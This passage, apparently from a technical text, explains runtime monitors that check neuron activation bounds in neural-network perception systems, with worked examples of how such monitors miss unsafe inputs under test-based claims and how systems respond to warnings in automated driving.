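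Some monitors check the network's neurons instead. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes one that stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron in a chosen layer. A verifier then tries to prove, by analysing only the later layers, that no combination of values within these limits leads to an unsafe output. If the proof succeeds, the output is safe whenever the monitor finds every neuron in the chosen layer within its limits, even if the input is unlike anything in training.

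The monitor is much less informative when the claim rests on tests instead of a proof. Suppose a network outputs h₁ + 50·|h₁ − h₂|, where the neurons h₁ and h₂ both range from 0 to 1 in the test data and are always equal there. The output never exceeds 1 in the tests. A new input that gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 produces an output of 50, but the monitor does not flag this input because each neuron is still between 0 and 1.

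*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) guarantees that if the monitor issues a warning, no training input was close to the new one, as measured by the monitored neurons. It doesn't guarantee that a training input was close when there is no warning. The monitor's construction also ensures that sufficiently small changes to a training input never cause a warning, which reduces false alarms but not missed ones.

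A monitor can also check the wrong values. One that checks only whether f's output is between 0 and 10 never gives a warning, because f clips everything to that range. It therefore misses x = 50, where s is wrong by 40. If we estimate how often a monitor misses unsuitable inputs from a sample, the estimate may be wrong for the inputs met in use. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) warns that test data for autonomous driving will very likely differ from what cars meet on the road.

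Checking the inputs doesn't reveal what the surrounding software does with the outputs. The input x = 12 passes the check for negative numbers, but the upper bound still fails if someone has added the step 10 − f(x). An engineer has to check separately that the software's result increases with f(x), and check again whenever the software changes.

The system also needs a way to respond to warnings. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) suggests switching to a backup with different training data or sensors, or to an emergency mode that ends operation as soon as possible. If the backup sends its output to the same software, the engineer has to show that this output also stays within the limit.
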